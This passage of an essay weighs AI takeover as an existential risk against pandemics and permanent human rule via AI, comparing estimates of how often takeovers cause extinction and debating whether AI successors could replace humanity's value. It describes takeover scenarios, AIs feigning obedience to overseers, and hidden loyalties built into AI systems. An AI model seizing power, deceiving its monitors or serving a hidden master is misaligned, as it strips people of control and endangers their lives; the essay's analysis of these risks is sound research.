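A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a harder objection. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches, rather than giving apples 1% of the pantry. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, yet always prefer an extra galaxy to humans, because even a billionth of its resources would be an enormous amount. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of what it had, however large that amount was. Humans often care in this way, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

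The critic thought this was a habit of human minds, and a poor model for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt found it plausible that a superintelligence would have some preferences that don't just grow with the resources available. Neither has much evidence, since humans are the only example. But the reply makes it less important than it first seemed that keeping humans alive would take few resources. If a small motive means a willingness to give up a fixed share of resources, however much that share could achieve, then the 85% figure has to rest on a view about how AI preferences form. Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to produce a slight preference for respecting the wishes of existing minds. Another commenter answered that if this were so, AI alignment would be 90% solved.

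The AI might also care about humans in a way that does not keep them alive. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared a little about humans might likewise prefer an improved version of us. Similarly, some of the aliens in the trading argument might pay more for a frozen copy of humanity, or an attractive zoo, than for people living as they choose. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that humans regard as nearly as bad as death. His critic thought we might be to such beings roughly what trees are to us.

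This disagreement affects the final figure more than any other. One reader of Greenblatt's notes could not put the chance of the AI caring even a little, with trade included, above 10–15%. If 15% replaces Greenblatt's 85% and his other premises stay the same, at least 85% of takeovers end in extinction. The same framework can therefore produce an extinction share of a quarter or nearly nine tenths, depending on one guess about the AI's motives.

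### How deadly the takeover itself would be

Greenblatt bases his 5% estimate for extinction from the takeover itself partly on a comparison with human coups, which usually kill few people. Several commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI doesn't need one. He replied that regimes that live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either. I think his argument about timing is better. An AI could build up power gradually, and until late in that process a massacre would only provoke a stronger response. By the time it could safely kill everyone, killing them would hardly improve its chances. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

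Another commenter feared that an AI would trigger a nuclear war as the quickest way to take over. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and he knew of no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, Levin expects a takeover to kill far more people. He thinks people are unlikely to passively let industrial expansion kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects their defences to hold up fairly well until they fail all at once, much as a pandemic becomes far deadlier when hospitals are overwhelmed and drug factories close. And he doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh how many galaxies it would give up to keep humans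 alive, because when current AI systems defy people, they often seem to have slipped into a hallucinating or malicious persona.

Levin concludes that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He compares AI takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal accidents kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. Similarly, he thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill around half of humanity.

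Even if he is right about the shape of the distribution, we still don't know how many takeovers cause extinction. His worst category includes both extinction and futures where the AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo. A death-toll definition can treat these alike, but under an extinction-only definition only the first counts, and none of his arguments is about how often the AI would keep a few people alive.

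### Other estimates

Levin gives a 29% chance to that worst category, 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures, so the 63% is not the chance of surviving a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. That matches counting only the first two categories as takeovers, in which case 29 out of 37, or about 78%, end in extinction or a zoo. This reading would also mean that he assigns no probability to a takeover that kills almost nobody.

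MacAskill's estimate is much more hopeful. In May 2026 he estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species lasts beyond 2100 is more than 50% and maybe 80% or more. But disempowerment covers more than takeover. He expects humans to feel pretty fine about most of the ways it could happen, and such gentle handovers presumably raise his estimate. He would also count a takeover in 2090 that led to extinction in 2150 as survival, while Greenblatt would count it as extinction.

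In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. He warned readers to treat such numbers as having half a significant figure. By these estimates, about half of takeovers would kill most people. "Most" means more than 50%, and he counted only deaths within ten years of building AI that could make human labour obsolete. The share of takeovers that cause human extinction in that period must therefore be lower than half, though he did not say how much lower.

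In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff starts from the frequencies of past events that superhuman AI might resemble. Averaging them in different ways gives a mean of about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction from AI by 2070, and about 16% to 26% for AI control of the resources that humans now have. The gap supports the view that AI could take a great deal without killing everyone. But the control figure is an expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover, so dividing the extinction figure by it does not give the share of takeovers that would end in human extinction.

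The gap also depends on which comparison one trusts. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff gets weighted averages over fifty years of about 4% for extinction and 14% for transforming society, his stand-in for control. For the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans among the other animals, he gets about 7% for extinction and 6% for resources being taken, so the gap disappears. People arguing that AI is dangerous use this second comparison most often. Freitas-Groff says that the more we anchor on what humans did to other animals, the more worried we should be.

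| Estimate | What counts | Time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Every human dead, including people altered beyond recognition against their will | 300 years after takeover | About 25% of takeovers; about a third after his later revision |
| MacAskill | End of the human species, given disempowerment | 2100 | Under 50%, maybe 20% or less |
| Levin | Extinction, or a tiny remnant in a zoo | None stated | About 78% of takeovers |
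| Christiano | More than half of humans dead | Ten years after AI can make human labour obsolete | About 50% of takeovers |
| Freitas-Groff | Human extinction from superhuman AI, with or without a takeover | 2070 | 0.03% to 4% |

### Who counts as alive

Survival may mean very little in some of these futures. An AI that kept a few thousand people in an enclosure and killed everyone else would not have caused human extinction. A commenter under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* pointed out that we would not get to choose what counts as existing, and that it might only mean being stored as a brain scan. Greenblatt agrees that a person whose scan is never run is dead, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run such scans would do so, because running them would take so few resources.

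The essay goes further and suggests that an especially stingy AI might let everyone now alive die, then restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives when doing so was less inconvenient. Whether that counts as extinction depends on whether one cares about the people or the species. Greenblatt would still count it as extinction, because he excludes humans whom an AI creates later without a real connection to those now living.

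The author expects better conditions. People make farm animals suffer because it is a cheap way to get something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans. If it kept them at all, it could treat them well using very few of its resources. Another commenter replied that this balance was fragile, because humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would have some real power if it valued them slightly more. The author accepted that the argument required a minimal level of alignment.

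### What an extinction-only count leaves out

If Greenblatt's estimate is about right, three quarters of AI's probability drops out under an extinction-only definition. Take Ord's 1 in 10 and suppose, as before, that nearly every takeover would destroy humanity's potential. An extinction share of 25% then gives 1 in 40. Greenblatt's revised figures give about 1 in 30, and MacAskill's 80% survival would give 1 in 50. Even Levin's 78%, which includes the zoos, gives only about 1 in 13. A ranking limited to this century should go somewhat lower than 1 in 40, because some of Greenblatt's extinctions would come after it ends. (Whether that puts AI below engineered pandemics depends on how far their figure falls too.)

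A death-toll definition excludes fewer takeovers. If half of humanity dies in expectation, at least 44% of takeovers must kill a tenth of people or more. With a smaller share, the average could not reach one half even if those takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed just under a tenth. But the deaths may not all occur within five years, and some of the deaths Greenblatt counts are alterations that mortality statistics would not record.

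Greenblatt thinks people's priorities probably shouldn't change much if they decide that a takeover would kill 25% of humanity instead of 90%, or that it has a 10% chance of causing extinction instead of 90%. His reason is that humans would lose control of the future either way, and the future would probably be much worse for it. That is a good reason under a potential-based definition. But for someone who counts the stakes in present lives, as Gowers does, the difference between 25% and 90% is more than five billion deaths.

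## The view that replacement by AI may be no catastrophe

Some people doubt Greenblatt's premise that a future outside human control would probably be much worse. AI systems that killed everyone would still be here afterwards and would presumably carry on building, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. If they lived well, or created other beings who did, most of the good that people hope for in the long-term future might come about without us.

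If an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value of the future, some AI takeovers may not be one. This is a claim about classification, and one can make it without welcoming a takeover, since killing eight billion people would be monstrous whatever came next.

### The impartial argument

Greaves takes an impartial point of view, which gives no special weight to humans. On her account, human extinction is a greater loss than the extinction of another species because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence that has raised their numbers and living standards and may one day let them settle space. Neither trait requires a human body, so AI successors could have both.

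In a footnote she relaxes the requirement further. She suggests that the underlying aim is for the long future to contain large numbers of beings with high welfare, and an AI that felt nothing could create them. On this view, an unconscious AI could kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe, if it then filled the galaxy with happy creatures of some other kind. A conscious AI could still cause one if it turned every star it reached into equipment and left the universe with only one contented mind.

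The argument has most force for total utilitarians, who judge a world by its total welfare. They usually treat extinction as far worse than other disasters because it would prevent an astronomical number of future lives. That reason doesn't apply to takeover if AI systems go on to create a comparable number of good lives. To class takeover with extinction by asteroid, total utilitarians need a further premise, such as that AI lives would contain little welfare. Defenders of replacement suspect that many people rely instead on an unstated preference for the human species. They compare replacement by AI to the way each generation dies and leaves the world to new people. This comparison understates the difference, since children take many of their values from their parents and usually replace them without violence.

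MacAskill shares part of this view. In the comments on Hutchinson's post, he wrote that AI systems that took power from humans would almost certainly go on to settle space. He therefore thinks that work on AI safety mainly affects who will be in charge of the long-term future, since a civilisation of some kind would exist either way. He estimated a chance of under 1% that some event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a chance of over 50% that some event in that period will meaningfully change the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation.

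MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) divides the threats in the same way. It covers AI takeover in a chapter on value lock-in, in the part about changes to civilisation's trajectory. It covers engineered pathogens in a chapter on extinction, in the part about keeping civilisation going. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, took lock-in to be the book's main concern apart from the importance of the future itself. In MacAskill's scheme, a takeover mainly threatens the quality of the future and a pandemic threatens its existence, so anyone ranking the two on a single scale has to weigh quality against existence.

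In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill points out that takeover is bad in the long term only if an AI civilisation would be worse than one under human control. He suspects that most readers will think it would be, and he does not claim that the harm would be small. But people who believe that extinction is the only event with predictable effects in the very long run cannot consistently make that judgement. They can say that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one, but not which civilisation is better, so for them a takeover does no predictable long-run harm. MacAskill adds that anyone who does feel able to compare AI rule with human rule has no strong reason to refuse other comparisons, such as between a future under American dominance and one under Chinese dominance.

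### Actual loss and expected loss

Nobody knows what AI successors would be like, so anyone who defines existential catastrophe by lost value has to decide how to treat that uncertainty. Greaves contrasts two ways of doing so. The first definition uses the value actually lost. People living just after a takeover could then only estimate the probability that it had been an existential catastrophe, and it would turn out not to have been one if the AI eventually built something of great value. The second uses the expected loss, given the evidence available at the time, so a takeover could be an existential catastrophe when it happened and still turn out well.

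Under the first approach, which looks at actual loss, helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe. The small delay might change which children people later conceive, and a century on, one of their descendants might found a permanent world tyranny, causing the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds this a little strange but allows that it may be correct. It doesn't follow that anyone should have tried to stop you from helping, because for all anyone knew, leaving the person on the kerb was just as likely to end in disaster. One could exclude such cases by requiring the loss to follow predictably, but that definition would be close to expected loss. Greaves prefers expected loss and regards actual loss as a reasonable alternative.

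A potential-based definition raises a similar choice. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, then a takeover destroys hardly any potential as long as it leaves some chance of a superb AI civilisation. Greaves rejects this reading because even a world dictatorship would then not count as an existential catastrophe if there were a slight chance of escape. Both events should be judged by how much probability they move from good futures to bad ones, which expected value measures.

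The loss threshold can matter more for AI takeover than anything else in the definition. Greaves calls the threshold vague, which she thinks is appropriate because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague too. She suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an AI takeover this century has a probability of 10%. Given a takeover, there is a 60% chance that the future is worthless, meaning no better than an empty one, and a 40% chance that the AI civilisation keeps 90% of the value that humanity's own future would have had. The expected share kept is

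0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

so the expected loss is 64%. The table gives the probability, this century, of a takeover that counts as an existential catastrophe.

| How one judges takeovers | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| By expected loss, all takeovers together | 10% | 0% |
| By actual loss | 6% | 6% |
| By expected loss, good and bad kinds separately | 6% | 6% |

In the first row, every takeover has the same 64% loss, whether it leads to a flourishing AI civilisation or leaves nothing behind. All takeovers therefore count as existential catastrophes at the lower threshold of one half, and none do at the higher threshold. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could report its existential risk as 10% and zero because they use different thresholds.

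(Strictly, Greaves's formula compares a takeover with humanity's present prospects, which already include the 10% chance of one. On a scale where a future without takeover is worth 100, present prospects are worth 93.6 and a takeover reduces them to 36. The loss is then 61.5% instead of 64%, and no entry in the table changes.)

The first row is also very sensitive to the guess about AI's character. If b is the chance that a takeover leaves the future worthless, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.9b, which passes 50% when b is about 44% and 90% when b is about 89%. Someone using the 50% threshold whose estimate of b rose from 44% to 45% would have to raise AI's existential risk from zero to 10%, and such a small change in b should not affect a ranking that much.

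Judging each takeover by its actual loss keeps the estimate from jumping between the two thresholds. Bad takeovers count as existential catastrophes at either threshold because they lose everything, while good ones lose a tenth of the value and count at neither. With a 10% chance of takeover and 60% of takeovers bad, the chance of an existential catastrophe from takeover is 6%.

Someone who prefers expected loss can get the same result by treating takeover as two kinds of event. Takeover by an AI that will create nothing of value has a probability of 6% and an expected loss of 100%. Takeover by an AI that will create good lives has a probability of 4% and an expected loss of 10%. But if one kept dividing events until each contained a single outcome, expected loss would equal actual loss. Greaves notes that it is natural, though not compulsory, to deny that every set of possible outcomes is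 an event. A sensible division would use facts that hold when the takeover happens, such as what the AI wants, even if nobody can observe them. It would not treat "a takeover that goes badly in the end" as a kind of event, because that only describes the result.

The division is neat here because the two kinds are extreme. If the better AI civilisations kept only 30% of the value, and so lost 70%, all 10 points would count at the lower threshold but only 6 at the higher one. The choice of threshold still matters for mediocre futures, but not for the clear cases.

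There is also a case for leaving the 10% undivided. Suppose the AI's values are still unsettled when it takes power, and a later event settles them well. Expected value falls from about 94 to 36 at the takeover, then rises to 90 at the later event. People had strong reason to prevent the takeover and were then extraordinarily lucky. Greaves would let us call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the later event an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

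### Whether another species would take over from us

If the risk from AI is lower because something else might replace humans, the same test has to apply to pandemics. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another technological species would evolve if most other mammals survived. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so. Even if none did, he puts the chance that an alien civilisation would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates leave at most about a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that neither happens.

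MacAskill says a sceptic about long-term prediction might assume that these other civilisations would be, on average, as good as ours. Preventing human extinction would then be worth perhaps 75% less than people usually suppose. A pandemic that killed every human would have an expected loss of about 25%, which is below both of Greaves's thresholds, so human extinction would not qualify as an existential catastrophe. Judged by actual loss, about a quarter of such pandemics would qualify.

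In the invented example, allowing for the chance of good successors lowered the figure for AI from 10% to 6%, a fall of two fifths. MacAskill's estimates lower the figure for human extinction by pandemic by about three quarters. It would be a mistake to lower the figure for takeover because AI might replace us but leave the figure for pandemics unchanged.

The result changes again if one applies Greaves's formula literally, because its benchmark is the loss from human extinction, which depends on what evolves afterwards. If an empty future is worth 0, humanity's prospects 100 and the future after human extinction 75, the loss from extinction is 25, and that becomes the standard. A pandemic that killed everyone would cause the full loss of 25, so it would count at any threshold. A takeover by an AI that created nothing of value would cause a loss of 100, four times the standard, if the AI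 stayed in control and kept later species and aliens out. The two kinds of takeover taken together would cause a loss of 64, more than two and a half times the standard, and would now count at the 90% threshold as well. The good kind would cause a loss of 10, which is 40% of the standard and still too little to count.

The prospect of a replacement species can make AI look worse relative to pandemics, because a pandemic leaves room for one to evolve and a hostile AI may not. One could avoid this by reading "the extinction of humanity" to mean that no other intelligent species later arises on Earth either, which brings the standard closer to an empty future. The choice between these readings matters a lot if MacAskill is right about evolution, but hardly at all otherwise.

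The evidence on that question is thin. According to Big Think, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks self-conscious, intelligent life is a likely result of evolution. He argues that intelligence has arisen several times by separate routes, citing crows that use tools, dolphins that solve problems and octopuses that escape from their enclosures. Ord agrees that a second chance for intelligence would be worth something, but calls it "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

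The animals Conway Morris cites are good evidence that cleverness evolves repeatedly, but weaker evidence that another species would accumulate culture and build advanced technology, as MacAskill's argument requires. As far as anyone knows, that has happened only in our own lineage. Greaves lists the origins of life, multicellular life and intelligence as steps that may each have been very unlikely. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave the first two in place. If the third was very unlikely, a second civilisation is unlikely to arise however many mammals survive.

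The expected loss also depends on the kind of pathogen. MacAskill's estimate of more than 50% assumes that most other mammals survive. Mirror bacteria might kill animals and plants as well as people, and one commenter under Hutchinson's post asked whether his figure of under 1% allowed for them. If intelligent life could not evolve again on Earth, only the aliens could take humanity's place, and the expected loss would rise from 25% to about 50%.

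If Ord is right and no aliens are coming, a pandemic that kills everyone destroys nearly all of the future's value, while a takeover destroys only 64% of it on average. The replacement argument then lowers the risk from AI relative to the risk from pandemics. By how much depends on whether AI systems would make better successors than whatever else might come after us.

### Whether the successors would be worth having

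Yudkowsky and Soares would probably find the 40% in the example too high, since they doubt that a superintelligence would care about consciousness or happiness. Many people who expect AI to be conscious start from functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a computer could have experiences, but the systems that win a takeover might have none, or might have unpleasant ones.

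AI successors could also suffer, or create beings who did. Such a future would be worse than an empty one, so a takeover could lose more than 100% of the future's value. In the example, 60% of takeovers lead to worthless futures. Suppose some of these instead led to futures as bad as humanity's would have been good. If they made up more than 26% of all takeovers, the expected loss would exceed 90%, and every takeover would count as an existential catastrophe even at the higher threshold.

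Another doubt is that AI systems may not care about friendship, beauty, fairness or whatever else makes a life go well, and our own values are our only guide to what those things are. Defenders of replacement reply that "our values" could mean yours, those of people now alive, or those of the species across its history, and that these conflict. They also object that we can't judge a future by how closely it matches human preferences if those preferences are what is in dispute. They say we know almost nothing about an AI civilisation, so it could be much better or much worse than ours, and nobody should assume either.

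That kind of ignorance does not make the two equal in expectation. If good futures are a small part of what a powerful mind might aim at, a mind with arbitrary goals will usually fail to bring them about, while at least some humans are trying to. How much this helps the critics depends on how arbitrary an AI's goals would be. Hutchinson notes that present systems have learned many human concepts from training on human language. These systems might be closer to us than a civilisation descended from raccoons would be. But the raccoons' descendants would almost certainly have feelings, and an AI that understands the concept of kindness is not necessarily kind.

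The 40% has to be the chance of a good future given that the AI has already seized power against its developers' intentions, and perhaps killed a great many people. An AI that did this is more likely than others to give little weight to anyone else's welfare. An AI might seize power out of benevolence, but a person who thinks well of AI systems in general should think somewhat less well of the ones that take over.

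### What "humanity" includes

These arguments value humans for what they can experience and do. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that this leaves something out, though she agrees that bodies alone are not enough. She thinks humanity would be over, even with members of the species still alive, if a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, if a catastrophe left one couple with no prospect of rebuilding the population, or if every life were wretched. These cases suggest that "humanity" includes reason, culture and flourishing.

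One might conclude that humanity just is those capacities, and that machines could carry them on. Finneron-Burns observes that this view has a startling implication, which is that if AI systems could live much better lives than people, it might be right to let them replace us. The philosopher Derek Shiller accepted a version of that conclusion in 2017, writing that on these assumptions "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to the AI systems.

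She thinks many people will reply that they care about reason and culture in human beings. Her definition therefore includes human bodies alongside reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, replacement by AI would end humanity even if the machines could do everything humans can, and it would be no better than an extinction after which nothing replaces us. She borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams to explain why bodies should matter. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species has these capacities, but it does to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

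This probably describes how most people would feel about being replaced. It does not refute the impartial argument, because it accepts that replacement need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. The two sides disagree about whether to take that point of view. An impartial critic will say that people have used kinship to justify a good deal of cruelty to outsiders. Finneron-Burns could answer that people may prefer their own children to strangers' children without being cruel to anyone.

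Her definition also affects the ranking, and not always in AI's favour. A takeover that left billions of people powerless but still reasoning, creating and living well would apparently not end humanity. A pandemic that left one couple alive would end it, although an extinction-only definition would count the pandemic only if the couple also died early.

### Losses that successors could not make good

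Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, writes that many people think human extinction would be a catastrophic tragedy but agree less on why. The reason matters here because only some of the possible reasons would still apply if good AI successors replaced humans.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad, so extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is also bad, and may be far worse than the deaths.

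Two of Torres's examples show the difference between equivalence views and further-loss views. In one, a superintelligence persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. In the other, it kills everyone with drones and synthetic pathogens. Someone with an equivalence view presumably has no objection to the first extinction and finds the second unimaginably terrible. Someone with a further-loss view thinks both are tragedies, if the superintelligence has no moral value of its own.

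If it does have moral value, the answer depends on which further losses one has in mind. Torres lists several that philosophers have proposed:

- the welfare of an enormous number of future people
- unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe
- the only beings known to act for moral reasons
- the particular things people cherish, from singing to family celebrations
- the memory of the dead

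AI successors could supply the welfare if they were sentient, and could probably finish the science even if they weren't. They might act for moral reasons, though a history of mass murder would count against them. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and a universe full of alien pleasures would not preserve the songs and celebrations we already love. An AI trained on human writing might also keep every record of the dead without caring about any of them. The replacement argument is therefore strong against people who worry about total welfare, but much weaker against people attached to human life in particular.

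Torres also warns that these people may think they agree that humanity must survive when one means *Homo sapiens* and another would be content with machines. Under Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, a superintelligence that killed every member of our species would not have caused human extinction. Torres says this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the killing of everyone.

Person-affecting ethics holds, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. A BMJ blog post applies this to extinction: people who will never exist cannot be harmed by their own absence. This is often a problem for those who think extinction is uniquely bad, but it also counts against the replacement argument. If failing to create happy people harms nobody, then creating a thriving civilisation of happy machines does nothing to make up for the people they killed, and leaving the universe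 empty would not add to the harm.

People who think that existence contains more suffering than good would judge the successors differently. Torres calls people pro-extinctionists if they think a world without humans would be better, and notes that most of them condemn any violent route to it. In their view, a pandemic that killed everyone would at least end human misery. A takeover by sentient AI might spread misery to other stars, so they could consider it worse than the pandemic because civilisation would survive, the same outcome that reassures utilitarians.

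Torres holds, with some qualifications, an equivalence view. On this view, extinction differs from other catastrophes only in degree, because it involves the most deaths possible, although Torres adds that knowing everyone was about to die might cause a special despair. A takeover and a pandemic that killed the same people with the same suffering would be equally bad. The takeover's rank would not depend on whether the AI went on to create billions of happy minds or a galaxy of unconscious machinery.

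## The view that permanent rule by humans using AI outranks takeover

Under a potential-based definition, a catastrophe can happen without anyone dying or any AI disobeying. Suppose a president, or the head of an AI company, takes control of the world with AI systems that follow every instruction. The population survives and may be well fed. But if nobody can ever remove the ruler, nearly everyone has lost their say over the future, just as they would in an AI takeover. Greaves lists a grim version of this among the outcomes that worry people who study existential risk, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently and most future people live in very poor conditions.

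Some longtermists now give permanent rule by humans using AI a higher priority than AI takeover. It would rank very low by extinction risk because, as Hutchinson notes, keeping other humans alive tends to be useful for humans' goals. A definition based on death toll would include only regimes that killed on an enormous scale.

### How obedient AI could make power permanent

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers willing to fire on crowds, officials to collect the taxes, and engineers to keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. AI systems that could do all these jobs would free a ruler from having to persuade anybody, and a general strike would achieve little if machines already did most of the work.

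Seizing power with AI might also take fewer people. The plotters in an ordinary coup have to recruit others, any of whom might talk. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could do the work of a huge skilled workforce without the risk that a recruit would leak the plan. The leaders of a company that automated its own research and pulled far ahead of its rivals might be such a group. Someone could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the army that bought them while serving one person.

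The ruler then has to stay in power. Hutchinson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly make rulers immortal, perhaps as uploads. A mortal ruler could leave instructions for machines to enforce. Human successors tend to reinterpret a founder's wishes, but computers can store exact copies of the instructions in many places and check them for errors. Hutchinson refers readers to a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer.

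A regime that outlived its ruler in this way would not be an AI takeover, because the AI systems would still be doing what their makers intended, even though no living human controlled them.

Other cases are harder to classify. A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a totalitarian ruler might hand more and more control to AI to stay in power, making an AI takeover easier and perhaps sooner. A ruler who had dismissed the people able to monitor the AI would have to trust it. If the AI were only pretending to obey, the result would be an AI takeover with a human figurehead. Attempts at permanent human rule may therefore make AI takeover more likely, and a forecaster should avoid counting the same catastrophe under both headings.

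### Whether it destroys humanity's potential

Greaves tests the word "potential" on a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on which of three things one means by humanity's potential.

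If potential is the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship is not an existential catastrophe, because a free future remains possible. Greaves thinks that result is wrong, and also objects that, strictly speaking, perhaps nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate every human, so extinction wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe either. One could exclude possibilities too remote to take seriously, but that already uses probabilities to decide which possibilities count.

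If potential is expected value, the dictatorship is a catastrophe. On the scale used earlier, extinction is worth 0 and humanity's present prospects are worth 100. Suppose a future spent entirely under the regime is worth 5, and its overthrow would bring humanity back to 100. The expected value is then

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

so the dictatorship costs about 94% of the future's value and counts even at a threshold of 90%. The escape hatch makes very little difference. If the regime were worth nothing at all, the chance of overthrow would have to reach 10% before the dictatorship stopped counting at the 90% threshold, and 50% before it stopped counting at the 50% threshold.

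Greaves also considers a compromise Ord mentioned, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. She rejects it because a dictator would resign if everyone did the best thing available, but dictatorships are worrying precisely when we don't expect people to behave well.

Under this compromise, AI takeover could remain an existential catastrophe even if permanent human rule did not count as one, at least until the ruler died and left machines that nobody could overrule. The ruler is part of humanity, so abdication is something humanity could do. An AI that has seized power is not part of humanity on most definitions, and good behaviour by humans might not remove it. The table compares the dictatorship with an AI takeover that spares humans and leaves them a 1% chance of regaining control.

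| Meaning of "potential" | Permanent human rule, 1% chance of overthrow | AI takeover that spares humans, 1% chance of regaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best future still possible | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | Not a catastrophe while the ruler could still step down | A catastrophe, if the AI's own future is worth little and nothing humans do could improve their chances much |
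| Expected value | A catastrophe, if the ruler's future is worth little | A catastrophe, if the AI's own future is worth little |

Someone who argues that permanent rule by humans using AI is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity might one day escape it, must also exclude an AI takeover with the same chance of escape. Greaves concludes that "potential" should mean expected value, and under that definition both can count as existential catastrophes.

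### How bad the ruler's future would be

The 5 out of 100 was for a grim regime, but rulers need not be cruel. In the March 2025 written forum debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill described a world he called Common-sense Eutopia. A very large population lives extremely well, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, science is complete, and the Earth is a natural paradise. But people never leave the solar system, and their society ends when the Sun dies in about five billion years.

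Suppose a ruler provides all of this but forbids anyone to leave the solar system or choose another ruler. If the value of a future grows in proportion to the number of happy people in it, this ruler has given up nearly all of the value the future could have had, since MacAskill estimates that civilisation could affect around 10^22 stars. Permanent rule of this kind would then count as an existential catastrophe at any ordinary threshold, even though the ruler is benevolent. It would also lose more value than rule by a vain person who filled the galaxy with moderately happy subjects.

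MacAskill finds it hard to believe that Common-sense Eutopia has so little value. On the proportional view, one should give it up for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the same society at 20 times the size, because the gamble is worth twice as much in expectation. He thinks that would be a mistake. If the value of a future has an upper limit, the paradise might be close to it, and the ruler's main offence would be the loss of political freedom. (MacAskill adds that views of this kind have serious problems too, and he has no positive view that he is excited about.)

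There is some reason to expect a better future under a human ruler than under an AI that had seized power, because even a selfish human probably enjoys company and knows what happiness is like. If so, a smaller share of permanent human regimes than of AI takeovers would lose enough value to count as existential catastrophes, and human rule would have to be more likely than takeover to rank first. For example, if half of permanent human regimes and four fifths of takeovers met that threshold, human rule would have to be more than 1.6 times as likely as takeover.

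People who care most about preventing suffering might rank the two differently, since a dictator could keep people miserable for a very long time. A commenter suggested that longtermists were paying more attention to futures full of suffering and therefore less to extinction. Hutchinson agreed that such futures are a reason to care less about extinction, but thought the strongest arguments for expecting them concerned AI alignment rather than humans holding power.

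A permanent regime could also be bad without being an existential catastrophe. A loss of 30% of the future's value, for example, would fall below both thresholds Greaves considers reasonable. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against treating existential risk as all that matters. According to a machine-written abstract, MacAskill and Assadi expect AGI-enforced governance and early space settlement to lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power this century, so choices well short of an existential catastrophe could permanently change how good the future is. Someone persuaded by this could reasonably work to prevent mild dictatorships while leaving them out of a ranking of existential risks.

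### Whether any regime could last that long

Hutchinson doubts that long-run effects are predictable, and this doubt applies to human regimes too. She expects the effects of what people do to fade, often within years and especially over centuries and millennia. This matters a great deal under an expected-value definition, because a regime that eventually falls leaves most of the future intact.

A permanent regime would need a very low annual chance of being overthrown. A regime with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each year has a better than one in three chance of lasting a thousand years, which is longer than almost any state has lasted, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. To keep the total chance of overthrow down to 1% over a billion years, the annual chance would have to average about 1 in 100 billion. AI would have to remove nearly every way that regimes end to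 achieve this, because even making rulers much safer than any in history would not be enough.

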